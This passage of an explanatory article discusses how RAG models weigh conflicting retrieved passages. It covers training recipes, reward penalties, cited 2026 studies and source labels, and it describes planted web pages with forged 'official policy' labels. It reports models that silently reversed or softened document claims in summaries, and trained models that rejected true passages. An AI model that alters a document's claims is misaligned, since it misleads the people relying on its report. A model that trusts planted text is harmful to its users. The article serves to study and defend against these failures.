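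The researchers then told the models to check whether each source's statistics were consistent. For some models, the results are more encouraging than the researchers' conclusion that such prompts produce only blanket scepticism. With this instruction, the weight Opus 4.5 gave the impossible statistics fell by 0.24, while the weight it gave the valid ones fell by only 0.05. GPT-5.4 distinguished less between them, with falls of 0.19 and 0.15. A more detailed checklist helped GPT-5.4 tell the two apart, but whoever wrote it had to know the flaw in advance.

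*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) found that asking GPT-5.4-Mini for a balanced answer barely reduced the share of its claims that another retrieved document contradicted. On 100 contentious questions, the share fell from 51% to 50%.

### A training recipe

If prompts are not enough, a developer can train the model on the judgement itself. A full recipe could combine parts of existing methods.

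The developer asks the model thousands of questions without any documents and records which ones it gets right. The developer then prepares two passages for each question, one true and one false, in the same style and of the same length. If the false passages were clumsier, the model would learn to detect clumsy writing. Some questions should concern recent changes, so that the true passage contradicts what the model learned earlier.

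Next, the developer labels some passages with their true origin, leaves others unlabeled and forges labels for the rest, so that a false passage appears to come from the insurer's current booklet. The model should learn to use a label when it has one and to be more careful when it has none. From the forged labels, it learns not to rely on a source's name alone when other evidence contradicts the passage.

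The model then answers each question with its passage, and the developer rewards it according to what it could have known:

| Right answer available from | Best response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage | Give it | +1 |
| Passage only | Switch to the passage's answer | +1 |
| Memory only | Keep its own answer | +1 |
| Neither | Say that it doesn't know | 0 |

Any wrong answer earns a penalty of −*c*, and declining to answer always earns 0. The size of *c* determines how cautious the model becomes. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, so it should answer only when

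$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With a penalty of 99, it should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Suppose passing a question to staff costs the insurer €5. The higher penalty would suit questions about deadlines if a wrong answer costs €500, and the lower one would suit questions about opening hours if a wrong answer costs €10. A developer that trains one model for everyone has to choose one penalty or teach the model to adjust to the stakes.

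Many models seldom decline to answer when they are not rewarded for declining. Schuster and colleagues showed 13 models two contradictory tables without sources, with nothing to favour either table, and offered "Can't be answered" as an option. Eight of the models gave that option a probability below 10%.

Finally, the developer tests the model on subjects and kinds of source that were not in the training data. The developer should report separately how often the model rejects false passages and how often it rejects true ones, because a single accuracy figure can hide a large increase in rejections of true passages.

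### SABER and CR-DPO

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, carried out the first and last parts of this recipe, though without origin labels. For each of four small open models, they recorded in about 69,000 cases whether the model's answer from memory and its answer from a passage were right. They then built SABER, a system that leaves the generator unchanged and adds two small trained predictors. The generator reasons through the question three times from memory and three times from the passage, then assesses its reasoning. The predictors use the generator's internal numerical states to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. If both estimates fall below 50%, the system can decline to answer.

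With Llama-3.1-8B, SABER answered 65% of the questions, and 16% of those answers were wrong. Ordinary RAG, when allowed to say "I don't know", answered 73%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. A deployer can also move SABER's 50% threshold without retraining, which partly solves the problem of relying on a single penalty.

For comparison, the team also trained the models with CR-DPO, an earlier method that changes the generator itself. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a developer shows a model pairs of responses and training makes the better one more likely. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ConflictBank, a set of questions with many misleading passages:

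| | Correct when only the passage was right | Correct when only memory was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 100% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| CR-DPO | 50.3% | 85.8% | 52.3% |
| SABER | 97.0% | 88.1% | 80.2% |

CR-DPO trained the model to resist false passages, but the model also rejected about half of the true passages it needed. The same method raised accuracy from 57.1% to 84.2% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, most of which the model could answer from memory. Training a model to doubt retrieved text is therefore useful for questions it can already answer, but harmful for questions it can't.

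The table can be used to calculate when CR-DPO does better than ordinary RAG. Let *s* be the share of conflicts in which the passage is right and memory is wrong, excluding cases where neither is right. Ordinary RAG then gets 100*s* + 1.7(1 − *s*) percent of the conflicts right, and CR-DPO gets 50.3*s* + 85.8(1 − *s*) percent. The two are equal when *s* is about 0.63, so ordinary RAG, which always follows the passage, does better if passages are right in more than 63% of the conflicts. For SABER, the threshold is 97%.

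These thresholds apply to one model and one set of questions, but they help explain why an insurer and a general search engine need different amounts of doubt. When the insurer's current booklet contradicts the generator's memory, the booklet is almost certainly right, perhaps more than 97% of the time. At that rate, even SABER could do harm. On the open web, where anyone can plant a page, passages that contradict the generator's memory will be wrong more often.

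SABER needs access to the generator's internal states, which a deployer that rents a model usually doesn't have, and it runs the generator many times for one answer. It may not detect the broker's mistake either, because the model is unlikely to judge its own reasoning implausible when the deadline is wrong but ordinary.

### When models reject what a document states

Doubt can also make models worse at tasks that only require reporting what a document contains. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one and contradicted it in the other. A faithful summary could add a separate warning but could not change, soften or omit the claim.

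Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with. When the researchers told it to reason step by step first, the rate for documents it disagreed with fell to 10.3%. The rate for documents it agreed with also fell, to 42.4%, because the model became suspicious of claims that were correct but surprising. It often described such documents as satire or a thought experiment.

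Some of these documents contained dangerous medical claims or prejudice, and many people would want a model to object to those. But the researchers saw the habit grow during ordinary training in models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the gap between the two kinds of document grew from 4 to 31 points after DPO. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that silently reversed a document's claim rose from 6% to 47%. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that preference training penalizes a model heavily for repeating a false claim and only lightly for an unfaithful summary.

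A model trained to doubt retrieved text may reject a true document. Suppose an insurer shortens its deadline to 30 days. If the generator learned in training that 90 days is normal, it may treat the 30 in the insurer's booklet as an error. If it has also learned to correct errors silently, it might give the customer the wrong deadline of 90 days. Developers can reduce this danger by penalising silent corrections and rewarding answers that state the doubt openly, such as "The booklet gives 30 days, which is unusually short", so that staff or customers can check the figure.

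### Labels a model can rely on

To tell a current policy from a withdrawn one, a model needs a reliable label. As with a source's opinion, the label's value depends on how much more often it accompanies true passages than false ones. Suppose 80% of true passages about deadlines carry the label "current policy" and only 2% of false ones do. The label then multiplies the odds that a passage is true by 40. If careless filing or forgery puts it on 40% of the false passages, the label only doubles those odds. A model trained when the label multiplied the odds by 40 will keep giving it that weight until someone retrains it or instructs it otherwise.

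Several methods depend on accurate labels. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that multiplies each passage's similarity score by a reliability factor for its type of source. In the insurer's example with embedding model B, the withdrawn booklet scored 0.99 and the current one 0.86. A factor of 0.5 for withdrawn documents would lower the first score to about 0.50 and rank the current booklet first. But this works only if the index records the withdrawal, and the paper limits its results to cases where such records identify the unreliable documents. *ReliableRAG* (2026) likewise treats correct credibility scores, 10 for genuine documents and 1 for planted ones, as an ideal case that sets the upper limit on performance. In its other test, a model estimates the scores.

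Even accurate labels may not help much if they don't bear on the question. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews an experiment that compared keeping and dropping the labels showing where each passage came from. Keeping them raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. For the insurer, "from our website" would be a weak label, because both booklets may have appeared there.

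The label also has to reach the model by a route an attacker cannot use. Anyone can type "Official policy, valid from January" at the top of a web page. If the insurer's software instead writes the label outside the retrieved text, in the part of the input reserved for the insurer's own instructions, a model with instruction-hierarchy training has some reason to treat that label differently from one inside the text. Before writing the label, the software can check a document's signature to see which publisher issued it. But if someone has tampered with the software or misfiled the booklet, no amount of training will enable the model to detect the false label, because it looks exactly like a true one.

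This affects who can fairly blame the developer. If the insurer labelled the old booklet as withdrawn and the generator still told the customer she had 90 days, the insurer can point to a failure that training could have prevented. If the passage arrived without a date, the developer can reply that the insurer left out the information the model needed to identify it as outdated.
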